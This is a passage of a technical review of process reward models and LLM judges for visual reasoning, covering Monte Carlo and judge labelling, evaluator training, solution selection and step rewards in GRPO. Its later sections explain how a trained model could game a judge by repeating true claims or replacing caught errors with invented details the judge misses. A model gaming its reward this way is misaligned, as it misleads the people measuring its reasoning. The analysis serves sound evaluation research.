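At the same correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1 / 0.391). All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

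M-JudgeBench suggests that a panel of multimodal judges would help with some biases but not others. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-4B have opposite length biases, so their errors could partly cancel. But every judge did worse than guessing on the pairs with a bare correct answer, so a majority vote would probably repeat the mistake. The same applies if every judge misreads the thermometer or stops checking once it sees the right answer.

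Human reviewers should therefore check some of the steps that every judge passed. If a developer sends them only the steps on which judges disagree, they will never find the errors that all the judges share.

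## How are a judge's labels used to train a smaller evaluator?

A developer with millions of steps to grade can have a large judge label a training set once, then train a smaller model on those labels. The smaller model needs less compute, so it can score steps while another model is being trained or is generating answers. But the labels include the judge's mistakes, and the smaller model will repeat some of them.

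### Where the labels come from

Most step labels come from people, Monte Carlo labelling or a judge. SVIP's labels from running code are a less common fourth source.

Monte Carlo labelling needs only the correct final answer. A model called the completer receives a solution up to a given step and continues it many times. A program then checks the final answers:

label = continuations that reach the correct answer / all continuations

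The fraction of continuations from a step that succeed is a soft label. Many developers convert it to a hard label, which counts the step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds. Wang and colleagues did this for VisualPRM, with 16 continuations for each step. Their solutions average 5.6 steps, so each solution needed about 90 continuations, whereas a judge can label all the steps in one call.

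The method measures whether a step can lead to the right answer, which is not the same as whether the step is true. Suppose the completer continues from a thermometer reading 16 times:

| Step | Question | Successful continuations | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reads 90 °C" (false) | Is the water at its boiling point? | 14 | 0.88 | correct |
| "Reads 90 °C" (false) | How far below boiling is it? | 1 | 0.06 | correct |
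| "Reads 80 °C" (true) | How long will a heater take to boil it? | 0 | 0 | wrong |

The misreading gets a high label on the original question because it still leads to "no". On the question about how far below boiling the water is, most continuations build on the misreading and fail. In one, the completer rereads the photo and corrects the mistake, which is enough to give the misreading a hard label of "correct". The true reading is labeled "wrong" because the completer never gets the heater calculation right.

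Some of these labeling errors are more common with stronger completers. *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a solution wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer continued from the mistake and failed, while a strong one noticed it and reached the correct answer, so the false step received a positive label.

Estimates of the error rate vary. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that hard Monte Carlo labels matched human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps from PRM800K, depending on the model used. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that labels matched human labels on 78% of steps with a weak completer and 83% with a strong one, using steps from 50 questions in the same dataset. Both studies used text-only mathematics.

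Indirect evidence suggests that visual labels are also too lenient. Monte Carlo labelling marked about 10% of the steps in VisualPRM's training data as wrong, while people marked about 32% of the non-neutral steps in VisualProcessBench as wrong. The questions and solutions differ, so the comparison is rough.

### What the evaluator learns

A process reward model (PRM) gives each step a score r between 0 and 1, based on the image, the question and the solution so far. Developers usually train it to minimise the cross-entropy between its scores and the labels y:

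loss = −Σ [y × log r + (1 − y) × log(1 − r)]

The loss is a sum over the steps. If the PRM scores a step 0.9 and its label is 1, the step adds 0.11 to the loss. If the label is 0, the step adds 2.30. Training therefore moves the score towards the label, even when the label is wrong.

A judge often gives different labels to similar steps. If the PRM can't distinguish the steps, the loss is lowest when it gives each one their average label. Suppose a judge labels 100 similar steps, all of them correct. If it wrongly fails 20, the score that minimizes the loss is 0.8 for every step, and a cutoff of 0.5 passes them all. If it wrongly fails 60, that score is 0.4, and the same cutoff fails them all. Training can average out a judge's occasional mistakes, but if the judge mislabels most steps of some kind, the PRM can learn to mislabel all of them.

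Other evaluators write critiques. They learn to reproduce the judge's whole text, including its explanations, one token at a time:

loss = −Σ log p(next token | image, question, solution, earlier tokens)

When an evaluator explains its verdicts in text, a developer can read its reasons and can train it to solve the problem before grading. But it has to generate that text, whereas a process reward model (PRM) can score every step in one pass. Verdicts also make up only a small part of the text the evaluator learns from, and it can learn bad explanations along with good ones.

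### Comparing the three sources

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained separate PRMs on Monte Carlo, judge and human labels, using text-only mathematics. The Monte Carlo and judge labels covered the same 860,000 solutions, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The human labels came from PRM800K.

They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, where an evaluator must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. F1 here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. They also used each PRM to choose the best of eight solutions, and scored each choice only on whether its final answer was right.

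| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench, average F1 | Easiest part (GSM8K) | Hardest part (Omni-MATH) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |
| Judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |

The evaluator trained on human labels scored highest on ProcessBench, with less than a third as much data as the others. But the human labels covered different problems and solutions from the other two sets, so only the comparison between judge and Monte Carlo labels is controlled. Training on the judge's labels worked better than training on Monte Carlo labels on average, but worse on the easy problems in GSM8K.

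On Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels accepted only 54% of the fully correct solutions, while the one trained on judge labels accepted 95%. The Monte Carlo PRM probably rejected so many because the completer often failed on hard problems even after a correct step, so the PRM learned to score correct steps too low. However, the judge-trained PRM located the first error in only 22% of the flawed solutions.

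The order reverses for best-of-8 because that test checks only the final answer. A PRM that penalises a solution like B, which has a false reading but a right answer, may pick another solution whose answer is wrong. Monte Carlo labels suit the test better because they estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. After the last step there is nothing left to continue, so the label records whether the answer is right.

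Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also tested PRMs on ProcessBench solutions with right answers but wrong steps. A PRM trained on an older set of Monte Carlo labels located the error in 4% of them, while the one trained on human labels located it in 38%. A developer who tested only with best-of-8 would miss this difference.

The reversal is small. The three best-of-8 results are within one point of each other, and all are below the 66.2% from choosing the most common of the eight answers. The team multiplied the step scores, which may also have affected the order. Multiplying suits PRMs trained on judge or human labels, but Monte Carlo-trained PRMs did better when only the last step's score counted.

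### Keeping the labels that agree

Monte Carlo labelling and judges fail for different reasons, so agreement between them is a useful sign that a label is correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if both methods located the error at the same step, which left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A process reward model trained on this subset did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels.

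The team then used the same filter for its released PRMs. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the judge that had helped label its data and 46.5 for a PRM of the same size trained on that judge's labels alone. The released model may also have benefited from more data, since a related experiment in the same study kept 1.5 million of 3 million solutions.

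Wang, Liu and colleagues filter by agreement between a weak and a strong completer instead. On their 50 questions, the labels were 94.1% accurate where the two agreed. That is close to what independent errors would produce:

(0.782 × 0.834) / (0.782 × 0.834 + 0.218 × 0.166) = 0.947

Agreement between two strong judges is weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement between a judge and a different labelling method, because two judges are more likely to make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

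Monte Carlo labelling would probably pass every step of solution B. If the judge catches the misreading, the two methods disagree and the filter removes the solution from the training set. If the judge misses it, they agree and the false label stays. Either way, the PRM gets no correctly labelled example of a misreading that leaves the answer intact. Despite the filtering, the released 7B model located 54% of errors of this kind in text mathematics, but visual misreadings may be harder to learn from other examples.

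A judge can also fix Monte Carlo labels. Xie and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter judge read the successful continuations and discount any that reached the right answer by correcting the step being labeled. This raised agreement with human labels to between 67% and 69%. The method would fix the thermometer label that depended on one continuation rereading the photo, but not the label of 0.88, because the continuations behind it reach "no" without correcting anything.

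Training a PRM on the repaired labels raised its ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3. Repeatedly replacing labels that differed sharply from the PRM's own scores, and retraining it each time, raised the score to 57.4. In one example, a solution claims that 481 is prime, although it equals 13 × 37. The PRM trained on the original labels scored that step 89 out of 100, the one trained on the repaired labels scored it 43, and the final one scored it 36.

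Another approach is to drop doubtful solutions. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used an enlarged version of VisualPRM's training data, with 565,000 solutions. They favoured solutions that contained both correct and wrong steps and whose steps labelled correct had high success rates. A PRM trained on the best 10% matched one trained on the full set on VisualProcessBench.

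They argue that a "correct" label based on one or two successes out of 16 often belongs to a wrong step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that requiring more successes before calling a step correct made their PRMs worse, and Wang and colleagues report the same for VisualPRM. A higher threshold also labels correct steps as wrong when the problem is hard, an error that dropping doubtful solutions avoids.

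### Chain-of-Step

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2025) applied judge labels to visual questions in *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards*. They first used 300,000 examples from GPT-4o to train models to write solutions in clearly marked steps. Each step has a name, a detailed thought and a reflection that connects it to the image and the earlier steps.

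GPT-4o then served as the judge. It received the image, the question, the correct answer and the steps, and was told to explain its view of each step before listing the ratings. A "good" step is correct and makes real progress. A "neutral" step has minor flaws or is too abstract to help, and a "bad" step is wrong or misunderstands the question. A program turned the ratings into two labels:

| Rating | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
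|---|---|---|
| Good | correct | correct |
| Neutral | correct | wrong |
| Bad | wrong | wrong |

The rule lets the outcome affect the step labels. Both thermometer solutions begin with the same misreading. If GPT-4o rated this misreading neutral both times, as a minor flaw, the step would count as correct in solution B and wrong in solution A. The PRM would then learn to judge a reading partly by the solution's outcome, which is the main weakness of Monte Carlo labels.

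The team combined 100,000 examples labelled this way with 100,000 labelled by the Monte Carlo method, which used 16 continuations per step. They then trained InternVL2.5-MPO-38B, a 38-billion-parameter model, on the combined set with cross-entropy loss. This model is smaller and needs less compute than many judges, but it is much larger than the 8-billion-parameter models it was later used to train.

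On questions it had not seen, the PRM matched 87.3% of step labels, and an 8-billion-parameter version from the same model family matched 85.7%. These figures measure agreement with more labels from GPT-4o and the Monte Carlo method, so a PRM that copied all their mistakes would score 100%. The study doesn't report what share of the labels were "correct". If it was 85%, a program that labeled every step "correct" would score almost as well as the PRM.

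Final-answer results are more informative because they are checked against known correct answers. The table shows LLaVA-NeXT-8B's average accuracy on three visual benchmarks (MathVista, MMStar and M3CoT). The "start" column gives its accuracy after it had learned the step format. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse solutions, while GRPO samples a group of solutions and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

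| Training method | Start | Reward for final answers only | Reward from the PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.8 | 60.5 | 61.8 |
| GRPO | 57.8 | 61.2 | 63.0 |

The PRM added 1.8 points with GRPO and about 1.2 with DPO. In both cases, rewarding final answers alone accounted for roughly two-thirds of the total gain. The PRM's advantage appeared on all three benchmarks, so it is less likely to be due to chance, although the study gives no margins of error.

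The PRM reward also depended mostly on the answer. By default, the PRM's score for the final answer counted for 80% and the average score of the steps for 20%. When the team used the PRM to choose among 16 solutions, accuracy first rose and then fell as they increased the weight on the step scores. With DPO, using only the PRM's answer scores did slightly worse than checking the answers against the known ones (60.0 against 60.5), so the gain came from adding the step scores.

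Training LLaVA-NeXT-8B on the step format and then applying three rounds of DPO raised its score on the full set of six benchmarks from 52.1 to 64.2. The format training accounted for 8.7 of those 12.1 points. A stronger starting model, InternVL2.5-MPO-8B, rose from 69.4 to 73.4, with 1.6 points from the format training and 2.4 from DPO.

Step scores also affected the length of the models' solutions. When only the final answer counted, solutions grew longer with each round of DPO. With the PRM, they first became shorter and then slowly lengthened.

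Chen, Lou and colleagues tried to use the labels more directly by building a preference pair at every step from the PRM's best and worst candidates. Accuracy on M3CoT fell from 67.4% to 64.8%. They think the candidates were too similar, since a continuation of a good step is usually good too, and that the model therefore learned to avoid both. They also acknowledge that neither source of labels is fully reliable. They did not train a PRM on each source separately, so the results don't show how much the judge contributed.

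### ProJudge-173k

Ai and colleagues trained small models to write critiques. Their training set, ProJudge-173k, contains 173,354 solutions from two sources, covering mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology.

For about 15% of the set, GPT-4o started from correct solutions and wrote three to five flawed versions of each. It recorded which steps it had changed, the type of error and the reason. These labels should be accurate because GPT-4o inserted the errors itself, but inserted errors can differ from the ones models make when solving problems.

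The other 85% are real solutions by nine multimodal models. GPT-4o graded each step, named the type of any error and explained it. These errors are realistic, but the labels are only as accurate as GPT-4o's judgment. The team removed solutions whose labels were contradictory or incomplete, or whose errors were too repetitive.

During training, the evaluator sometimes graded a solution directly and sometimes solved the problem first, then used its own solution as a reference for grading. Adding the solve-first examples raised InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy on ProJudgeBench from 83.4% to 84.5%. On problems from OlympicArena, a source not used in training, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 85.1%.

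The table compares the trained model with its original version and with GPT-4o. Apart from the first row, each figure is the percentage of human-marked errors whose type the model identified correctly.

| Measure | InternVL2.5-8B, before | InternVL2.5-8B, after | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps marked correctly | 25.6 | 84.5 | 85.1 |
| All errors | 6.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |
| Reasoning | 8.2 | 54.0 | 52.9 |
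| Visual interpretation | 0 | 31.0 | 9.6 |
| Knowledge | 1.7 | 15.1 | 16.1 |
| Numerical calculation | 8.2 | 22.1 | 40.9 |
| Symbolic calculation | 1.8 | 8.3 | 27.2 |
| Question understanding | 1.1 | 3.2 | 30.1 |

The rise from 25.6% to 84.5% overstates how much the model learned about errors. A model that called every step correct would score 78.4%, so about 53 of the 59 points only bring the trained model up to that level. Some of those points may come from learning to return a usable list of verdicts. The rise in correctly named errors, from 6.8% to 45.4%, is better evidence of learning, because a model that called every step correct would score zero on that measure.

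Overall, the small model matched the judge that labelled its training data. This result is useful even without the surprising score on visual errors, because a laboratory can run an 8-billion-parameter model on its own computers.

### How can a student beat its labeller?

The trained model identified more than three times as many visual errors as GPT-4o. Two other small models trained on the same data also beat GPT-4o on this measure, scoring 25% and 32%, so the result is probably not due to chance in one training run. Ai and colleagues do not explain the result.

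Averaging out GPT-4o's mistakes can't fully explain why the student names more visual errors than GPT-4o does. If GPT-4o named only about 10% of visual errors when it labelled the training set, most steps with a visual error would have another label or none. A student that learned the usual label for these steps would name fewer visual errors than GPT-4o.

GPT-4o may have labelled the training set more accurately than it graded the benchmark. The training set includes many school problems, in which misread diagrams may be easier to spot. The filter against repetitive errors could also have increased the share of visual errors.

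The planted errors are another possible cause, since each has a known type. But the published prompt for planting them includes the problem and its solution as text, with no image. Errors planted this way could teach the student what a description of a visual error sounds like, but not how to compare a step with a picture.

The most likely explanation seems to be that the student uses the "visual" label more readily. The benchmark gives credit only for naming the right error type, and the student did much worse than GPT-4o on calculation and question-understanding errors, so it may have labeled some of those errors "visual". Measuring how often it applies the visual label wrongly would help settle this. Running it without the images would also help, because a student that relies on them should then find far fewer visual errors.

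The text-only result from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues is a clearer case of a student outperforming a judge. In that work, the labels contained information the judge lacked, because Monte Carlo labelling had tested each step against the known answer.

### Which errors carry over?

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) traced a judge's errors through 814 training runs. Its judges supplied rewards directly instead of labelling data for an evaluator, and the questions were text-only. The models being trained had 7 to 8 billion parameters and learned to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know".

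A judge's mistakes about single answers barely carried over to new questions. On training questions, a judge rewarded its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. The student had mostly memorised the answers that the judge wrongly accepted.

A judge's mistakes about a whole kind of question did spread to the model trained on its labels. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training on 750 questions in all, Llama-3.1-8B refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously got right. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it still gave most of the correct capitals.

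To check the cause, Yue and Vance copied another set of a judge's verdicts and changed only those for the 12 answers. The student refused 5% of the new questions when trained on verdicts that accepted all 12, and 90% when trained on verdicts that rejected them all. The problem would not have shown up in its overall accuracy or refusal rate.

The students were also stricter than their judges. Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. A cutoff on a PRM's scores has a similar effect, since a PRM trained on labels from a judge that fails 60% of similar true steps can fail all of them. A majority vote of five judges did not help, because all five were biased against the same answers.

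For visual reasoning, this suggests that an occasional misread thermometer in the labels will do little harm if the judge usually reads thermometers correctly. Labels from a judge that regularly accepts invented details are much more dangerous. GPT-4o missed fabricated content in 28 of 30 chart descriptions. If it labelled steps the same way, the average label for a fabricated detail would be 0.93, and adding more of its labels would make the PRM more confident that such details are correct.

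A developer should therefore have people check the labels separately for each kind of error before training. Where the judge is wrong more often than right, the labels need to come from another source, such as deliberately planted errors. In *StructReward* (2026), a strong model rewrites exactly one step of a solution with a correct answer, so the location of the change is known and the strong model doesn't have to grade anything.

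The errors used in training affect which mistakes an evaluator judges well. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small scoring layer on top of a multimodal model to prefer original image captions to altered ones. Two versions, trained on different halves of the alterations, tied on a general benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. An evaluator meant to catch misread thermometers should therefore be trained on deliberately inserted misreadings, including some that don't change the correct final answer.

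## Do step scores improve the models they are applied to?

Step scores can improve a model's answers without changing the model. The model writes several solutions to a question, and an evaluator's scores determine which one is kept. A developer can also train the model on the scores so that it writes better solutions. Selection needs extra compute for every question, while training needs it only once. But training gives the model many chances to learn which errors the evaluator misses.

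### Choosing among solutions

EVPV uses best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N complete solutions and so can help only if at least one of them is right.

Majority voting also uses several solutions, but it keeps the most common final answer and needs no evaluator. Suppose a model is asked how far the water is below its boiling point and writes eight solutions. In five it misreads the thermometer as 90 °C and answers 10 degrees, and in three it correctly reads 80 °C and answers 20. Majority voting picks 10. An evaluator would pick 20, but only if it read the thermometer correctly itself.

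Step-by-step selection samples several candidates for the next step, keeps the best and continues from there, as *VERDICT* does. It can remove a misreading before later steps build on it. However, the evaluator has to choose a step before the later ones are generated, and the model can't undo a bad choice.

Ong, Pala and colleagues (2025) compared these methods in *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*. To train their PRMs, they had GPT-4.1 write solutions that separated perception steps from reasoning steps. OpenAI's o4-mini judged the steps in order and stopped at the first error. The team also ran 16 continuations from each step, a form of tree search, to get Monte Carlo labels. They dropped any solution that o4-mini passed if the Monte Carlo labels disagreed.

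That left 290,000 solutions with 1.3 million steps. The check worked in only one direction, so the labels for the 77% of solutions in which o4-mini found an error depend on its judgment alone. It found an error in 97% of the solutions to RAVEN, a set of abstract puzzles that supplied most of the data. Either GPT-4.1 was very poor at these puzzles or o4-mini was too strict. Even so, PRMs trained on these labels chose better solutions than PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels alone.

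Choosing solutions with the 7-billion-parameter PRM raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 44.8% to 48.9%, and Gemma 3 27B's from 47.5% to 55.9%. The gains were about 2 points on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge, and up to 21 points on the abstract puzzles in PuzzleVQA.

Most of this improvement came from sampling several solutions. The table shows average accuracy in percent on the four benchmarks where Ong and colleagues compared all the methods, using the same PRM.

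| Model | Single solution | Majority vote | Step-by-step selection | Average of step scores | One score per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.2 | 53.5 | 51.7 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.7 | 53.2 | 52.1 | 52.7 | 55.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51.3 | 59.7 | 58.9 | 57.5 | 59.6 |

Both methods that scored individual steps did worse than a simple vote. The PRM worked best when it gave a whole solution one score, although it was trained to score steps. Ong and colleagues suggest that the full context makes the score more reliable. With VisualPRM, the methods differed by only about a point, so the advantage may be specific to their PRM.

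The last column is also slightly too high, because the published figure for each benchmark is the higher of the scores from two versions of the PRM, one trained on all the data and one on a balanced subset. The version trained on all the data averaged 54.0%, 55.6% and 59.2%, which is 0.4 and 2.4 points above voting for the two smaller models and half a point below it for the largest.

Finding wrong steps and choosing good solutions seem to be different skills. The team's 3-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) scored 61.9 on VisualProcessBench and its 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 58.6, but the larger model was as good as the smaller one or slightly better at choosing solutions. Using an untrained evaluator can lower accuracy, which fell by about 1 to 3 points on each of the four benchmarks when Qwen2.5-VL-7B selected its own steps.

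### The gain from perception labels

About 86% of the errors that o4-mini found were in perception steps. To measure how much the labels for perception errors helped, Ong and colleagues trained PRMs without the solutions that contained those errors. Average accuracy after selection fell by 2.3 to 3.1 points for the 7- and 12-billion-parameter models, and by 0.5 to 1.6 points for the 27- and 32-billion-parameter models. Larger models probably misread images less often, so the PRM has fewer perception errors to detect.

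Leaving out those solutions removed about two-thirds of the training data, which could itself have lowered accuracy. But the balanced subset, with less than half the data, did about as well as the full set, so the missing perception errors are the more likely cause.

A direct test supports this. The team took 1,000 correct descriptions of puzzle images and had GPT-4.1 make one small change to a copy of each. The 7-billion-parameter PRM scored an F1 of 70.3 at telling the originals from the altered copies. Without perception labels, it scored 33.3, the same macro-F1 as a program that marks every description as correct.

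### Reinforcement learning with step scores

All the studies below use GRPO, which turns the rewards of a group of solutions into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group contains four solutions to the thermometer problem. Two are fully correct, solution B has a false reading but the right answer, and solution A has a false reading, a false boiling point and the wrong answer. The table compares a reward based only on the answer with one based half on the answer and half on the share of true steps.

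| Solution | Answer only: reward | Answer only: advantage | Answer and steps: reward | Answer and steps: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (two copies) | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.70 |
| B | 1 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| A | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.71 |

With the answer-only reward, training reinforces solution B as strongly as the correct solutions. The step reward roughly halves that reinforcement. Step rewards matter more when every solution in a group has the right answer. The answer-only rewards are then identical, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

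Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, target the false words themselves. They trained an evaluator called PERCEVAL on Gemini 2.5 Pro's checks of the visual claims in solutions. PERCEVAL compares each claim with the image and returns the exact text of any that are false. The training method then lowers the advantage A of each token in that text:

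new advantage = A − α × |A|

They set α to 0.1, so in the example, the words "reads 90 °C" in solution B would have an advantage of 0.52 instead of 0.58. Training would still make the misreading more likely, but by slightly less than the rest of the solution.

The effect on accuracy was correspondingly modest. GRPO with answer rewards raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average across eight benchmarks from 53.9% to 58.2%, and PERCEVAL raised it further to 59.8%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 57.3% to 62.6% with GRPO and to 63.7% with PERCEVAL. On V\* Bench, which tests small details in large images, the smaller model gained 3.1 points from PERCEVAL, or six of the 191 questions.

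Accuracy on MathVision, a benchmark of competition mathematics, rose by 3 points for both model sizes, although PERCEVAL had graded only perception questions during training. Min and colleagues conclude that better perception carried over to mathematics. But with the penalty's α set to 0.03 or 0.3, the smaller model did worse on MathVision than with no penalty. Min and colleagues chose 0.1 after comparing results on four of the benchmarks they report, so the gain may be partly due to that choice.

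PERCEVAL can also guide a model while it answers, by cutting off the solution just before the first false claim and having the model continue from there. With up to 16 rounds of this, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 89.5% on V\* Bench, compared with 85.9% for a vote among 16 solutions. On BLINK, a broader test of perception, the figures were 49.5% and 48.4%. This method probably beat voting because it gives the model another chance to use the image, whereas voting only counts existing answers.

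### Rewards directly from a judge

A developer can skip the trained evaluator and have a judge grade solutions during training. Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful GRPO*, used Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B in this way to train models on questions about spatial relations. The judge checks two things:

- **Consistency:** whether the final answer follows from the written reasoning, without looking at the image.
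- **Grounding:** whether each sentence's claims about the image are correct, incorrect or absent. The judge skips sentences with no visual claim, and the score is the share of the remaining sentences that are correct.

A program also checks any regions the model marks in the image against known regions. Both judged rewards count only when the final answer is right. Otherwise, a model could earn them for solutions like A, which is wrong but consistent.

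Instead of fixing the weight of each reward, Kancheti and colleagues set a target for it and adjust the weight after every batch:

new weight = old weight + 0.05 × (target − batch average)

If 75% of the correct answers in a batch follow from their reasoning and the target is 95%, the weight on consistency rises by 0.01. Once average consistency passes the target, the weight falls again. The method calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages, so that a reward with a wide spread doesn't dominate the others.

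Adding rewards for consistency and marked regions directly to the answer reward cut contradictions between reasoning and answer from 26.1% of solutions to 4.2%, but it lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The full method cut contradictions to 1.7% and raised accuracy from 65.2% to 67.2%. With fixed weights, accuracy was 66.3%, so adjusting the weights accounted for less than half of the gain.

*AutoRubric-R1V* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge a separate rubric for each question. First, the model being trained writes eight solutions. If more than three reach the right answer, a text-only language model compares those solutions and lists the steps they share. This produced rubrics for 67% of the training questions, averaging 3.5 items each. During training, another text-only model, gpt-oss-20b, checks what fraction of the rubric items each new solution satisfies.

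In one example, two solutions give the correct length of a line, 24 cm, but only the first derives it properly. The second calculates 22.4 and then writes 24 anyway. An answer-only reward would be the same for both, whereas their rubric scores were 1.0 and 0.17.

The improvement depended on having rubrics specific to each question. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 53.0% with answer rewards alone and 54.8% with these rubrics added. When the same judge used one general rubric for every question, accuracy was 52.6%, slightly lower than with no judge.

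Shared steps can still be wrong. If most of the correct solutions to the boiling question misread the thermometer as 90 °C, that reading could become a rubric item. The model that writes the rubric isn't given the photo, so it couldn't detect the error. Training would then reward the misreading and penalise solutions that correctly read 80 °C.

*Genesis* (2026) uses a written reference solution for each question. A judge scores whether the steps are valid, cover the reference and are consistent with one another, but the final answer carries more weight than these three scores together. The resulting 32-billion-parameter model scored 18.6 points higher than its base model on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. Almost none of that gain came from the judge's scores, since training on the same data with answer rewards alone gave 66.42% and adding the judge's scores gave 66.47%. The judge's scores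 helped more on LogicVista, a test of visual logic, where they added 2.2 points.

### Right answers and faithful reasoning

The table compares training on answers alone with training that also uses step rewards. Accuracy is the average over each study's own benchmarks, so it is not comparable across rows.

| Study | Accuracy | Faithfulness | Faithfulness measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues, 7B | 62.6% → 63.7% | – | – |
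| Kancheti and colleagues, 7B | 65.2% → 67.2% | contradictions 26.1% → 1.7%; correct visual sentences 72.7% → 86.0% | GPT-5.4 |
| Jia and colleagues, 7B | 53.0% → 54.8% | contradictions 21.8% → 12.6% | GPT-4o |
| *Genesis*, 32B | 52.4% → 53.2% | – | – |

Step rewards added between 0.8 and 2.0 points of accuracy, in line with the 1.8 points in the Chain-of-Step study. Faithfulness improved much more, but part of that gain only reversed damage from training with answer rewards. In Kancheti and colleagues' experiment, 1,000 steps of training with answer rewards raised accuracy from 57.7% to 65.1% and contradictions from 7.4% to 26.1%. In Jia and colleagues' test on 1,000 mathematics problems, 14.7% of the original model's solutions contained contradictions, compared with 12.6% after rubric training, a difference that could be due to chance.

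Avoiding contradictions is also a low standard. Solution A meets it because its false answer follows from its false steps. Only a grounding score tests whether the steps match the image, and only Kancheti and colleagues report one.

All the faithfulness figures in the table come from models. Kancheti and colleagues mention checking the grounding judge against human annotations, but the check they present compares how two models marked final answers. The two models agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.997), but that is not evidence that GPT-5.4 can distinguish true visual claims from false ones.

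### How a score can rise without better reasoning

Training rewards whatever raises the judge's score, and better reasoning is only one way to do that. For example, a solution with one true and one false sentence about the image has a grounding score of 50%. If the model repeats the true sentence three more times, the score rises to 80%, even though the false claim is still there.

Under the Faithful GRPO prompt, the judge should mark a restated true claim as correct but skip sentences that only repeat an earlier observation, so a model could still raise its score by repeating true claims. In one published solution, the trained model counts three giraffes in four of its five sentences. This example doesn't show that repetition caused the rise to 86.0%, but counting each distinct claim once would remove the incentive to repeat. A model could also raise its score by making fewer claims, or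 only very safe ones.

Training can also replace errors that the judge catches with errors that it misses. Suppose 20 of every 100 claims a model makes are false, of which 10 are misreadings that the judge catches and 10 are invented details that it misses. After training, the model makes 2 misreadings and invents 18 details. The error rate measured by the same judge falls from 10% to 2%, though the true rate is still 20%. A different judge that caught half of each kind would give a rate of 10% before and after training.

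A model trained on a judge's scores can learn to make errors that the judge misses, so the judge that supplies the reward should not also supply the final evaluation. Kancheti and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both used a different model for evaluation. Min and colleagues instead tested for the problem using flags from PERCEVAL, the judge that supplied their reward. The share of solutions flagged fell early in training and then levelled off, which they take as a sign that the model had not learned to deceive PERCEVAL. But the share could have followed the same curve if the model had learned to make some errors that PERCEVAL misses.

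Changing the judge only partly solves the problem, because different models often miss the same errors. Kancheti and colleagues also appear to have used the same prompts for both judges, so a loophole in the wording would affect both. Human graders should score a sample of solutions from before and after training, and final-answer accuracy is a useful separate check where the answers are known.

### Rewards without a judge

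*StructReward* uses a program instead of a judge to check results during training. The model must end every step with a short boxed result, such as "80 °C". For each question, the program has a reference solution from VisualPRM's training data that contains only the steps labelled correct. It goes through the model's steps in order and counts how many results match one in the reference. Each reference result can match only once, so repeating a correct result doesn't raise the count.

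The total reward for a solution is:

reward = 0.10 × format + 0.25 × answer + 0.75 × answer × matched share × (1 + 0.15 × consistency)

Format, answer and consistency are each 0 or 1, and consistency is 1 when the last step's result equals the final answer. Suppose the reference results are 80 °C, 100 °C and "no", and the program's numerical tolerance is small enough to reject 90 °C. A fully correct solution gets 1.21. Solution B matches two of the three reference results and gets 0.93. Solution A gets 0.10, for its format alone, because the step reward counts only when the answer is right.

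These rules take little compute, and anyone can check why a solution received its score. The program doesn't evaluate the explanation, so some kinds of gaming are harder because a persuasive one can't raise the score. But a correct result surrounded by nonsense still gets full credit, and a correct solution that takes another route may match few results and lose marks. The reference labels come from the Monte Carlo method, so some steps labeled correct will be false.

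Accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 points over the original Qwen3-VL models. That figure also includes the effects of supervised training on worked solutions and extra exercises in finding errors, so the step reward's contribution is probably smaller. The method suits mathematics and measurement, where a step usually ends in a number or formula. It is much less suitable for describing a photograph, because a program can't easily check whether two descriptions agree.
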